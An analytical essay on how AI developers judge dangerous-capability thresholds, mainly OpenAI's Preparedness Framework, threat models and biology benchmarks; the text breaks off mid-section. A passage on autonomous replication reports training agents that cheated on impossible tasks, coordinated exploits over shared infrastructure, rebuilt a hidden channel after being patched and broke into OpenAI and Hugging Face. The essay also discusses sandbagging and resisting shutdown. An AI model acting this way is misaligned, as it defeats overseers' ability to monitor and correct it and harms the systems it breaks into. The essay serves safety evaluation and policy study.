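# Evidence standards for dangerous AI capability thresholds: a plausible pathway and demonstrated ability

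## Capability thresholds and the two tests

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Examples of such abilities include helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person directing the attack. A developer can release a model below the threshold with ordinary protections. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to do more, which may mean tightening security against theft of the model, monitoring for misuse, or halting development until adequate safeguards exist. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

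The practice dates from 2023, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still credits that proposal as an influence. OpenAI released its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It was a "living document" on how the company would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models.

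Not every model needs heavy protection, because a model that cannot help with a weapon needs no filter against helping with one. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. As models improve, that argument will no longer hold. A threshold is an attempt to state beforehand at what point it will fail and what the developer must have ready by then.

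Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether there is a plausible pathway to harm, and the other is whether the model can follow it. Suppose a parent with a two-year-old keeps bleach on a high kitchen shelf. The parent can look at the kitchen and see a possible route to the bleach, from a chair to the counter to the shelf, with a cap to unscrew at the end. To find out whether this child can move the chair, make the climb and undo the cap, the parent has to watch the child, or hand over an empty bottle with the same cap and see whether the child can open it.

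A pathway is a specified chain of steps from a model's capability, through some actor or the model itself, to a severe harm. The pathway test is whether anyone has specified a plausible chain of this kind. The ability test is whether there is direct evidence that the model, or a person using it, can carry out the chain. A bottleneck, as safety researchers use the term, is a step at which actors without the model usually fail. A proxy is a safer or cheaper task whose result stands in for that of the dangerous one.

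### What OpenAI requires before it tracks a risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states both questions explicitly, so it is a good text to work from, though it is ageing. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training. As of early December 2026, the second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest.

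Under that text OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible. OpenAI must be able to "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area", with frontier AI enabling it.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The area contains a plausible threat model (a description of who could cause which harm, by which steps, and what the AI would contribute) that ends in severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
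4. Net new. Nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using tools of roughly 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

The pathway test is almost identical in wording to the first criterion. The "measurable" criterion is different from the ability test. It concerns whether a good test could exist, so a capability can satisfy it before any model has been tested. All five criteria apply to a category of risk rather than to a particular model.

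In the 2025 document, OpenAI identified plausible pathways that, by its own account, its models could not yet follow. It judged that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria, but reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. A finding that a pathway is plausible is a reason to start testing models, but it gives no information about how they will perform.

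OpenAI left some capabilities off the list. It placed nuclear and radiological weapons among its Research Categories, areas that it studies without the full system of thresholds. The general route to harm is known, but the detailed expertise is classified, and OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. The obstacle there is mainly to measurement. Autonomous replication, in which a model would survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, went into the same group because OpenAI considered the threat models too immature, with the pathway to harm still unclear. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether because it decided that the risks did not fit its criteria.

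The ability question comes up once there is a model to test. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations that measure proxies for the capability. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If OpenAI wants more evidence, it can commission "deep dives", which include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model and laboratory studies by outside parties. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the evidence as a whole and recommends a decision.

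Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A refusal to answer can look like ignorance, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which researchers often call a helpful-only model. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, would also distort the results. OpenAI says it would respond by finding a way to elicit around the sandbagging or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Even without sandbagging, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since a model that fails a test may still pass it later with better elicitation.

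The division between category and model is not exact. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI returns to pathways and works out how the planned release could lead to the harm, with one analysis for a malicious user and another for a model that causes harm on its own. By then, OpenAI is deciding only which safeguards to install.

### Who acts: the model or a person

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The table condenses OpenAI's wording. In it, a "zero-day exploit" is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and "hardened" means well defended.

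| Area and level | What the model must be able to do | Who carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offer, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | A person |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OR, with tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | An expert, or the model |
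| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets OR by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Mainly the model |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | With no person helping, discover flaws and build working zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels", for many well-defended critical systems in actual use, OR plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when told only the general aim | The model |
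| AI self-improvement, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | People, with the model |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, OR bring about a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The model, or the company as a whole |

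The right-hand column largely determines what evidence anyone can get. When a person carries out the steps, the evidence needed is a measure of uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. Measuring uplift requires human participants, a comparison group and a lot of time. In biology it also requires a proxy, because no responsible experimenter will let novices make a real pathogen. The High threshold sets the comparison at the tools of 2021, and the longer AI models have been part of ordinary life, the harder it is to find a comparison group that resembles 2021.

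When a model acts alone, testers can have it attempt the task without recruiting volunteers. For example, they can check whether its exploit works against a copy of a real system. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity can still be hard to apply, because its first condition covers "all severity levels" and "many" systems. One break-in, however serious, would not meet that condition, and the framework does not specify how many would be enough.

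Self-improvement differs from the other two areas. The High level concerns an effect on a workforce, which OpenAI can only estimate by watching its own researchers. OpenAI calls one of the two Critical conditions, a sustained speed-up in model progress, a lagging indicator. Its example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking just four weeks, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024. Since the pace must hold for several months, a company that waited for this evidence would learn that it had crossed the threshold well after doing so. The other condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not spell out what such an agent would have to do. The pathway to harm is also less direct than in the other two areas. AI progress would first speed up until current oversight could no longer identify and contain new risks, and the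 deaths or economic damage would come at some later point.

Small changes in wording can move a threshold from one column to another. In 2025, OpenAI defined the High level in cybersecurity as a model that removes bottlenecks. A year later, its restatement for regulators in California and the European Union defined the corresponding tier as a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. Most of the other text is the same. A tester could meet the 2025 wording with a record of the model's own attacks, but the later wording, read strictly, requires evidence of what small organisations achieve with the model's help.

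The requirements that follow from crossing a threshold also vary. At High, biology and cybersecurity both require security controls and protection against misuse before external release. Only cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, for large-scale use inside the company. Self-improvement at High requires only security controls. At Critical, the rule is the same in every category: OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), an early outside reading, Zach Stein-Perlman found the structure more sensible than that of the first version but was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". He also objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.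 The objection about assurance matters because even good evidence of a crossing leads only to the protection that the policy requires.

### Four combinations of answers

Either question can come out either way, which gives four situations.

| Pathway specified? | Ability shown? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Astra and cyberattacks, 1 September 2026: OpenAI concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold |
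| Yes | No | Astra and cyberattacks, 7 August 2026: OpenAI cannot exclude that it does |
| No | Yes | A model handles much longer documents than its predecessor, which adds little to what an attacker could already do |
| No | No | Autonomous replication, April 2025: immature threat models, and no evidence in the framework that any model could do it |

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, appears twice because the evidence changed while the pathway did not. Ruling out a capability means showing with stated confidence that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not do this for Astra. Twenty-five days later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold.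 Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it made the designation under the old text.

A "no" in the ability column can mean that testers tried hard and the model failed, that the test results were ambiguous, or that nobody could run a proper test, as with nuclear weapons. Each case needs a different response. When results are ambiguous, developers can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as above a threshold although the evidence has not shown that it is. OpenAI acknowledges doing this "even in the absence of direct evidence".

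A demonstrated ability with no identified pathway to harm is usually harmless. The Frontier Model Forum gives longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as an example of a change that may need no extra testing if it does not expand what an adversary could achieve. But a general gain in ability may matter along routes that nobody has written down, so one could set thresholds on general ability and leave the pathway open. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which concerns overall ability more than any single route to harm. The drawback of such a threshold is that a developer could not tell from a crossing which harm to guard against.

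### Kinds of evidence about ability

The Frontier Model Forum sorts developers' assessments into three types, which differ in cost and in how much they assume about the pathway.

Relative capability assessments rest mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. The developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for instance, the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. This method is quick and suits models that are clearly behind the most advanced ones. The developer doesn't have to analyze pathways again, but any error in its judgment of the older model carries over to the new one. The method is less reliable close to a threshold, where it would be most useful, because a small gain in score could correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.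 Benchmarks also leave out obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify the steps at which attackers usually fail. If the hard step for novices is wet-lab work (handling real biological material), testers examine whether the model can help a novice complete a laboratory procedure. Developers often compare novices using the model with experts, and consider the bottleneck still in place if the novices do far worse. Failure at one step is enough to rule out the whole pathway, provided that the step is necessary and the tester has elicited the model's capabilities properly, but success at one step establishes very little because an attacker must still complete the others. OpenAI likewise says that some of its tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.

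The main weakness of a bottleneck assessment is that it depends on which step the experts choose. A model that doesn't help with that step may still help in ways nobody tested, and an attacker could combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. The assessment tests ability, but it can be no better than the account of the pathway used to choose the step.

Threat simulations try to avoid this dependence on correctly guessing which step is the hard one by having people or models attempt a large part of the chain in one go. Novices might work through a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, so that researchers can compare success rates. For cyberattacks, the model might have to discover and exploit new vulnerabilities in a test environment without human guidance. The Frontier Model Forum regards simulations as the most direct widely available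 measure of risk, but with reservations. A success may overstate the danger because the experimenters supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which real attackers would have to find for themselves. A failure may understate it if the sample was too small to reveal a real effect, or if the model or participants would have succeeded in a slightly different scenario.

Simulations are also so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models. A developer that follows this advice will sometimes have only a benchmark comparison between the model it is about to release and another model that went through the full trial.

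## Threat models as evidence of a pathway

Somebody has to write a threat model before testers can probe a bottleneck or simulate an attack. Many of the harms have never happened, so the threat model is nearly all the evidence available for the pathway test. Some threat models resemble an engineer's analysis of how a bridge could fail, while others are closer to speculative fiction, and an outsider may struggle to tell them apart.

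### Building a threat model

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a harmful outcome as lying beyond a gate that an actor needs a ladder to reach. The gate is the point at which a specific harm becomes feasible for a specific actor. The ladder is made up of the resources that actor has, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs, while a lone amateur has few. AI adds some rungs but leaves others missing. The gate's height represents only how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be.

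CSIS proposes that evaluators measure six things: the harm; the actor and the resources they already have; the bottleneck the model removes or weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human work and physical constraints that remain; and any help the same capability gives defenders.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes three catastrophic cyberattack scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. In the financial scenario, the harm is an intrusion with "multibillion-dollar consequences". That could mean three billion dollars or three hundred billion, and only the larger sum would meet the bar for severe harm in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI considers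 both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations as possible actors. They would have to discover vulnerabilities, develop reliable exploits, chain the steps together and sustain the intrusion. OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that this takes.

How much a model helps depends on who is attacking. An intelligence service already employs people who write exploits, so the model mostly saves it time. A criminal group of five may have nobody who can write them, in which case the model supplies the missing skill. But the group would still have to stay hidden inside a bank's network and, if it wants money, move the proceeds somewhere nobody can recover them. The bank can also use a similar model to find the flaw first.

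Unlike the rungs of a ladder, the steps of a pathway differ from one another, so the image is slightly misleading. Someone who has nine of the ten things an attack requires still cannot carry it out without the tenth. In CSIS's examples, a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material, and can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the writer. The important question is whether the model helps a particular actor with the step that actor is stuck on.

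Developers set capability thresholds before they had explained much about how they arrived at them, as Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He called the thresholds "tripwires" and proposed five criteria for choosing them. First, the capability should connect to a plausible threat model, by which he means that a model with this capability, widely deployed without special precautions, would add to the risks society already faces. Second, the risk should be hard enough to reduce that it needs advance preparation. Third, the potential damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Fourth, the description should be concrete enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could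 in principle run. Fifth, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky's damage criterion requires the potential damage to remain high after people have responded to the threat. In his example, a model could be very good at fraud, but early incidents would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, and the potential losses would shrink before they became catastrophic. A threat model that leaves out the defenders' response will overstate the danger of many capabilities. Karnofsky also assumed that an AI acts as a remote worker would, through a computer and without a physical presence. This assumption excludes many pathways, but it also avoids speculation about what an arbitrarily powerful system might do.

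### What the model adds to existing tools

An actor who could already cause the harm with a search engine and a textbook gains little from a model. CSIS therefore asks how much risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. It likens this approach to the "marginal risk" guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack needs four steps and an actor with existing tools completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5. Each is the chance of completing that step given success at the earlier ones, since a person skilled enough for one step is often better than average at the next. The chance of completing the whole attack is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.018, or about one success in 56 attempts. A model that raises the third probability from 0.05 to 0.25 raises the overall chance to 0.09, five times as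 high, while one that makes the first step certain raises it only to 0.02. Estimating expected harm also requires the number of people who try, which a widely available model may increase because people seldom attempt what they are sure they will fail at.

The fivefold increase depends only on the third step, so the estimates for the other three could be badly wrong without changing it, provided that the model does not affect those steps. This makes a model's marginal contribution easier to estimate than the total risk. But deciding on safeguards requires some idea of both, because five times a negligible risk may still be negligible.

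The choice of which existing tools to use as a baseline also matters. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools of 2021. If a developer instead compared each new model with whatever was available last month, including its own previous model, every release might add only a little while the total kept growing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but OpenAI's framework allows a moving comparison at a later stage. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned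 that this could weaken standards collectively. Each company could then judge its own contribution to be small because other companies had already increased the risk.

### OpenAI's biological scenarios

OpenAI published its cyber scenarios but disclosed only the number and general outline of its biological ones. For the High level, where the concern is a novice making a known pathogen, OpenAI developed three representative scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of actor. It used them to build a framework that covers the whole course of an attack, and tests its safeguards against that framework. More generally, it considers how the bottlenecks would differ between lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents.

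OpenAI's hypothesis is that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge people pick up by doing the work. OpenAI also supposes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps. If so, one dangerous answer that slips through matters less, and refusals, blocks and account bans can together form a real obstacle. OpenAI therefore uses the threat model both to decide what to test and to partly justify tolerating an occasional failure in one layer of protection. If the hypothesis is wrong, the tests and the safeguards are both wrong for the same reason.

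The concern at the Critical level is an expert developing a new pathogen. OpenAI is preparing four scenarios for this level. It collected comments from expert reviewers and its Frontier Risk Council, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers who work on AI and biology. The workshop participants helped define five key bottlenecks: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

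OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level all fall under one of the five, novel design. Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on each test, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. This inference is reasonable in the case of an expert trying to create something new, since novel design is presumably a necessary step. But the Critical threshold has a second condition, that the model itself completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle, and this covers known, regulated agents as well as new ones. Known agents need no novel design, so poor results on design tests don't show that a model fails this condition. Laboratory automation looks like the more relevant bottleneck there. OpenAI says it is expanding its assessment to cover additional pathways.

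### More than a story

A pathway is easy to write but very hard to refute, because showing that one route to a harm fails doesn't show that every route does. If a critic shows that the third step is infeasible, the author can propose a different one. Adding detail helps less than one might think, since each detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as written.

How well supported a threat model needs to be depends on its use. If it only prompts OpenAI to start testing, a low standard of evidence makes sense, because a mistaken pathway leads to some wasted evaluations, whereas overlooking a real one could do far more harm. The same threat model needs much stronger support if a company relies on it to halt development, or to accept that an occasional dangerous answer will get through.

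Threat models would improve if their authors said what would count against them. OpenAI's claim about repeated, tailored help is a good candidate because it could be shown to be false. If novices in a harmless trial got past the hard step after a single answer, that would be evidence against the claim. If they failed despite unlimited good advice, that would suggest that the bottleneck was something other than advice. OpenAI does write that further laboratory studies may change its precautionary treatment of Astra as High, which comes close, but that statement concerns the model's ability. OpenAI's public account of the threat model includes no result that would lead it to revise the pathway.

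Threat models can also draw on past cases. Karnofsky described researchers who study historical catastrophes and ask how the risk of similar events would change if more people could cause them. This at least ties the estimate to real events. By his account, none of this work on his proposed tripwires had produced an in-depth public report by the end of 2024. History is also an awkward fit for the harms that developers most want to track. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be "net new", and it defines Critical capabilities as creating routes to harm with no ready precedent. The better the historical record for a complete pathway, the less likely the pathway is to qualify. History is more useful for estimating single steps, such as how often groups that wanted a weapon failed to make one, and at what point they failed.

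Estimating a probability for each step would reveal disagreements that a verbal description can hide. Two experts may both call a pathway plausible while one thinks the hard step succeeds one time in ten and the other one time in a thousand. Errors in the estimates multiply, so if each estimate in a four-step chain is double the true value, the result is sixteen times too high. The final figure would deserve little confidence, but the exercise would show which step affects it most and so where a test would be most informative.

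Developers publish very little of their threat modelling. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and they scored highest on risk modelling, with 41% and 31%. No company published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and no company scored above 10% for incorporating the results into its risk models. As written, the frameworks don't require a company to revise its account of the pathway when testing produces an unexpected result.

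These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so Meta's 41% is not evidence that its causal pathways are correct. Stelling and colleagues also scored only the frameworks, and a company may do better work in private.

If it does, few outsiders can confirm it. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight of safety decisions largely absent, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on internal audit. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Under the 2025 framework, the group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it receives. The workshop of 25 experts brought in valuable outside knowledge, but it was not quite a review, because the participants helped to define the bottlenecks, and people who have helped to write a threat model are not the best judges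 of it. A stronger check would be to give the finished scenarios to specialists who had no part in them and ask for the easiest route that OpenAI had missed.

### Secret details

OpenAI withholds the details of its three High scenarios in biology because they might pose information hazards, meaning they could help someone do harm. This is a good reason, but withholding the details prevents most biologists from checking whether the steps are right or whether the bottleneck is where OpenAI thinks it is. A company could also give this reason to hide careless work, and outsiders could not tell.

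OpenAI says it shared the material with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation. This is a real check, and probably the best kind available for dangerous material. Its value depends on who the reviewers were and how OpenAI handled any disagreements, but OpenAI's account of the scenarios gives neither the reviewers' names nor their conclusions. Publishing those facts would not help an attacker. A reviewer could state how many scenarios they read, whether the bottlenecks seemed right and whether OpenAI changed anything in response, without describing any steps in the scenarios. CSIS similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse.

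Arrangements for this sort of access already exist in a related area. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to assess the company from the inside. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules about publication. The assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not biological threat models, but a biosecurity specialist could probably read confidential scenarios under similar rules.

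Some parts of a threat model can be public. Meta published its cyber scenarios in a table that pairs each outcome with a threat scenario and the capabilities that would enable it. Stelling and colleagues reproduce one outcome, the automated compromise of a large company's network despite full patching and multi-factor login. That description teaches an attacker nothing, but it lets a security expert dispute whether this is the right outcome to worry about. The names of the five biological bottlenecks are similarly harmless, and they are enough for an outsider to notice that the current Critical tests address only one of them. Outsiders cannot check whether the steps would work without someone reading the confidential version.

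### Autonomous replication

The dispute over autonomous replication was about the pathway to harm, whereas in most disputes about thresholds the pathway is fairly clear and people disagree about the model's ability. Testers were measuring whether models could carry out the component tasks of replication, but OpenAI held that nobody had adequately worked out how replication would lead to severe harm.

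The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a model autonomy category. A model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction would have reached the Critical level by that ability alone. In April 2025 OpenAI split the category, making AI self-improvement a tracked category and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its research categories. OpenAI called the threat models for those two "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive, but said both deserved more research and could become tracked categories later.

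The new definition of replication was also narrower. The model must survive, spread and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, without using capabilities from the tracked categories. A model that spreads by breaking into computers therefore counts under cybersecurity. This leaves only a model that rents servers, earns money or steals it without hacking, and somehow causes a catastrophe.

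OpenAI's doubts about the pathway from replication to severe harm were reasonable. The middle steps are fairly easy to describe but the final harm is vague, whereas in a biological threat model the harm is obvious and the middle steps are doubtful. A thousand copies of a model that pay their own server bills would be alarming, but it takes a further argument to show how they would cause harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. Others had similar doubts. Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires include the automation of AI research but not replication. Stelling and colleagues report that the AI company Cohere rejected autonomy and self-replication risks in its framework, partly on the ground that research on them often lacked clear threat models.

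In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the change. He accepted that demoting nuclear and radiological risks was sensible prioritisation, but thought it "very clearly not true" that autonomy and replication were too immature to track. He wrote that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that a report published that week on RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that models were close to autonomous replication. He also objected that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", a separate category in the first version, and would now revise the framework once such risks became known. He thought that defending only against threats one can describe in detail was bound to fail, especially for autonomous systems.

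His first argument does not really answer OpenAI. RepliBench results are evidence about ability, and OpenAI could accept all of them and still say that it did not know how replication would cause a catastrophe. The broader objection is much better because it challenges the pathway test itself. If a model can copy itself and resist being switched off, people may lose the chance to correct whatever goes wrong next, and one can worry about losing that chance without knowing what will go wrong. A detailed pathway is a poor requirement when the danger is that the model will find routes its developers did not think of.

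Something similar happened in 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI found out after the activity caused an outage, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used while compromising both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 table of tracked categories, OpenAI had warned of models that could get past sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring, but the table doesn't mention models that break out in order to cheat on a test. This gives Mowshowitz some support, since OpenAI had described the general route publicly but not the details. A partial remedy would be to define categories broadly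 enough that an ability counts whatever the model's reason for using it.

The practical difficulty with replication is that OpenAI both develops the threat model and makes the decision that depends on it. The framework commits OpenAI to develop threat models for its research categories and review the findings periodically, and it lists making replication a tracked category as the potential response. It sets no deadline and does not specify what a mature threat model would have to contain. OpenAI's threshold decisions for Astra, announced in September 2026, covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, the same three categories as in April 2025.

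## Benchmarks that test single steps

Once a threat model has identified a hard step, testers in biology usually have to measure a model's ability at it through a proxy. In the kitchen example, the empty bottle was a good proxy because opening it takes the same grip and strength as opening the bleach. Most biology benchmarks are less similar to the step they stand in for. Many test something closer to explaining the step than doing it, like asking the child how the cap works.

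A benchmark score is evidence about a capability threshold only if success on the benchmark correlates with success at the real step and the cut-off is near the point at which the skill becomes dangerous. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to meet both conditions.

### Comparing the model with experts

Practical laboratory work is thought to be the main obstacle for novices. To test whether its models can help with this work, OpenAI gives them written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The table shows the four tests OpenAI used for the High threshold. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

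| Test | What it asks | Astra's score | Adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, some with images; the model must pick out every true statement | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in well-known published procedures | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn by doing the work or from colleagues | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
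| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in procedures that are not available online | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

For three of the tests, the indicative threshold is the 80th percentile of expert performance. To make TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves, then added questions about realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and their 80th percentile was 36.4%. With twelve people, that figure is close to the third-best score, so a different group might have moved it by several points. Astra's twelve-point lead gives some protection against this. The virology threshold comes from 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, and those answers were right 80% of the time.

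These cut-offs have the advantage of being based on measured expert performance, and an adviser who diagnoses failed experiments better than most experts could plausibly give a novice the help they lack. But the method doesn't show that danger begins at the 80th percentile rather than the 50th or the 99th. A comparison with experts can also hide how often the advice is wrong, which is what matters to a novice. Astra's scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench were fairly close, at 41% and 48%. It missed the ProtocolQA threshold and passed the TroubleshootingBench one mainly because experts did much better on the published procedures in ProtocolQA.

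Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the threshold. OpenAI then counted as correct another 16 questions that the model had refused or only partly answered, which raised the total to 54, well above the threshold. OpenAI calls this result a conservative upper bound, since the model may not have known all 16 answers.

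A later release narrowed the range. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI supplies only to organisations it has approved, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra but refuses less often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions on this test, compared with Astra's 29.2%. It scored 78.3%, or 85.0% after adjustment. The 80% threshold still falls between these two scores, so the underlying model is roughly at it.

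OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution because three of the four adjusted scores exceeded their thresholds. It thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may retire both. A test can saturate well below a perfect score if the remaining questions are ambiguous or faulty. Without those two tests, OpenAI would have one result above its threshold and one below.

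Even a very high score on questions like these does not settle whether a model has the dangerous ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests OpenAI's models before release. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's previous flagship model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists also worked with a helpful-only version of the model and found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both good and harmful uses, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

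Results like these explain why SecureBio has been changing its methods. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) described a shift from asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Evaluators can test this by running trials in which people use the model, or by giving the model longer tasks on a computer, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. On that task, SecureBio found that a helpful-only Astra recovered 83% of the original tools' performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tools. SecureBio's earlier report on Sol gave an average of 82%, so the apparent gain depends heavily on which tasks and which version of the model are compared.

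### Predicting the results of experiments

The Critical threshold concerns an expert who creates something new and dangerous, and a safe proxy for that is harder to find. OpenAI has models predict the results of experiments that others have already done. Three of the four current tests use unpublished data, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

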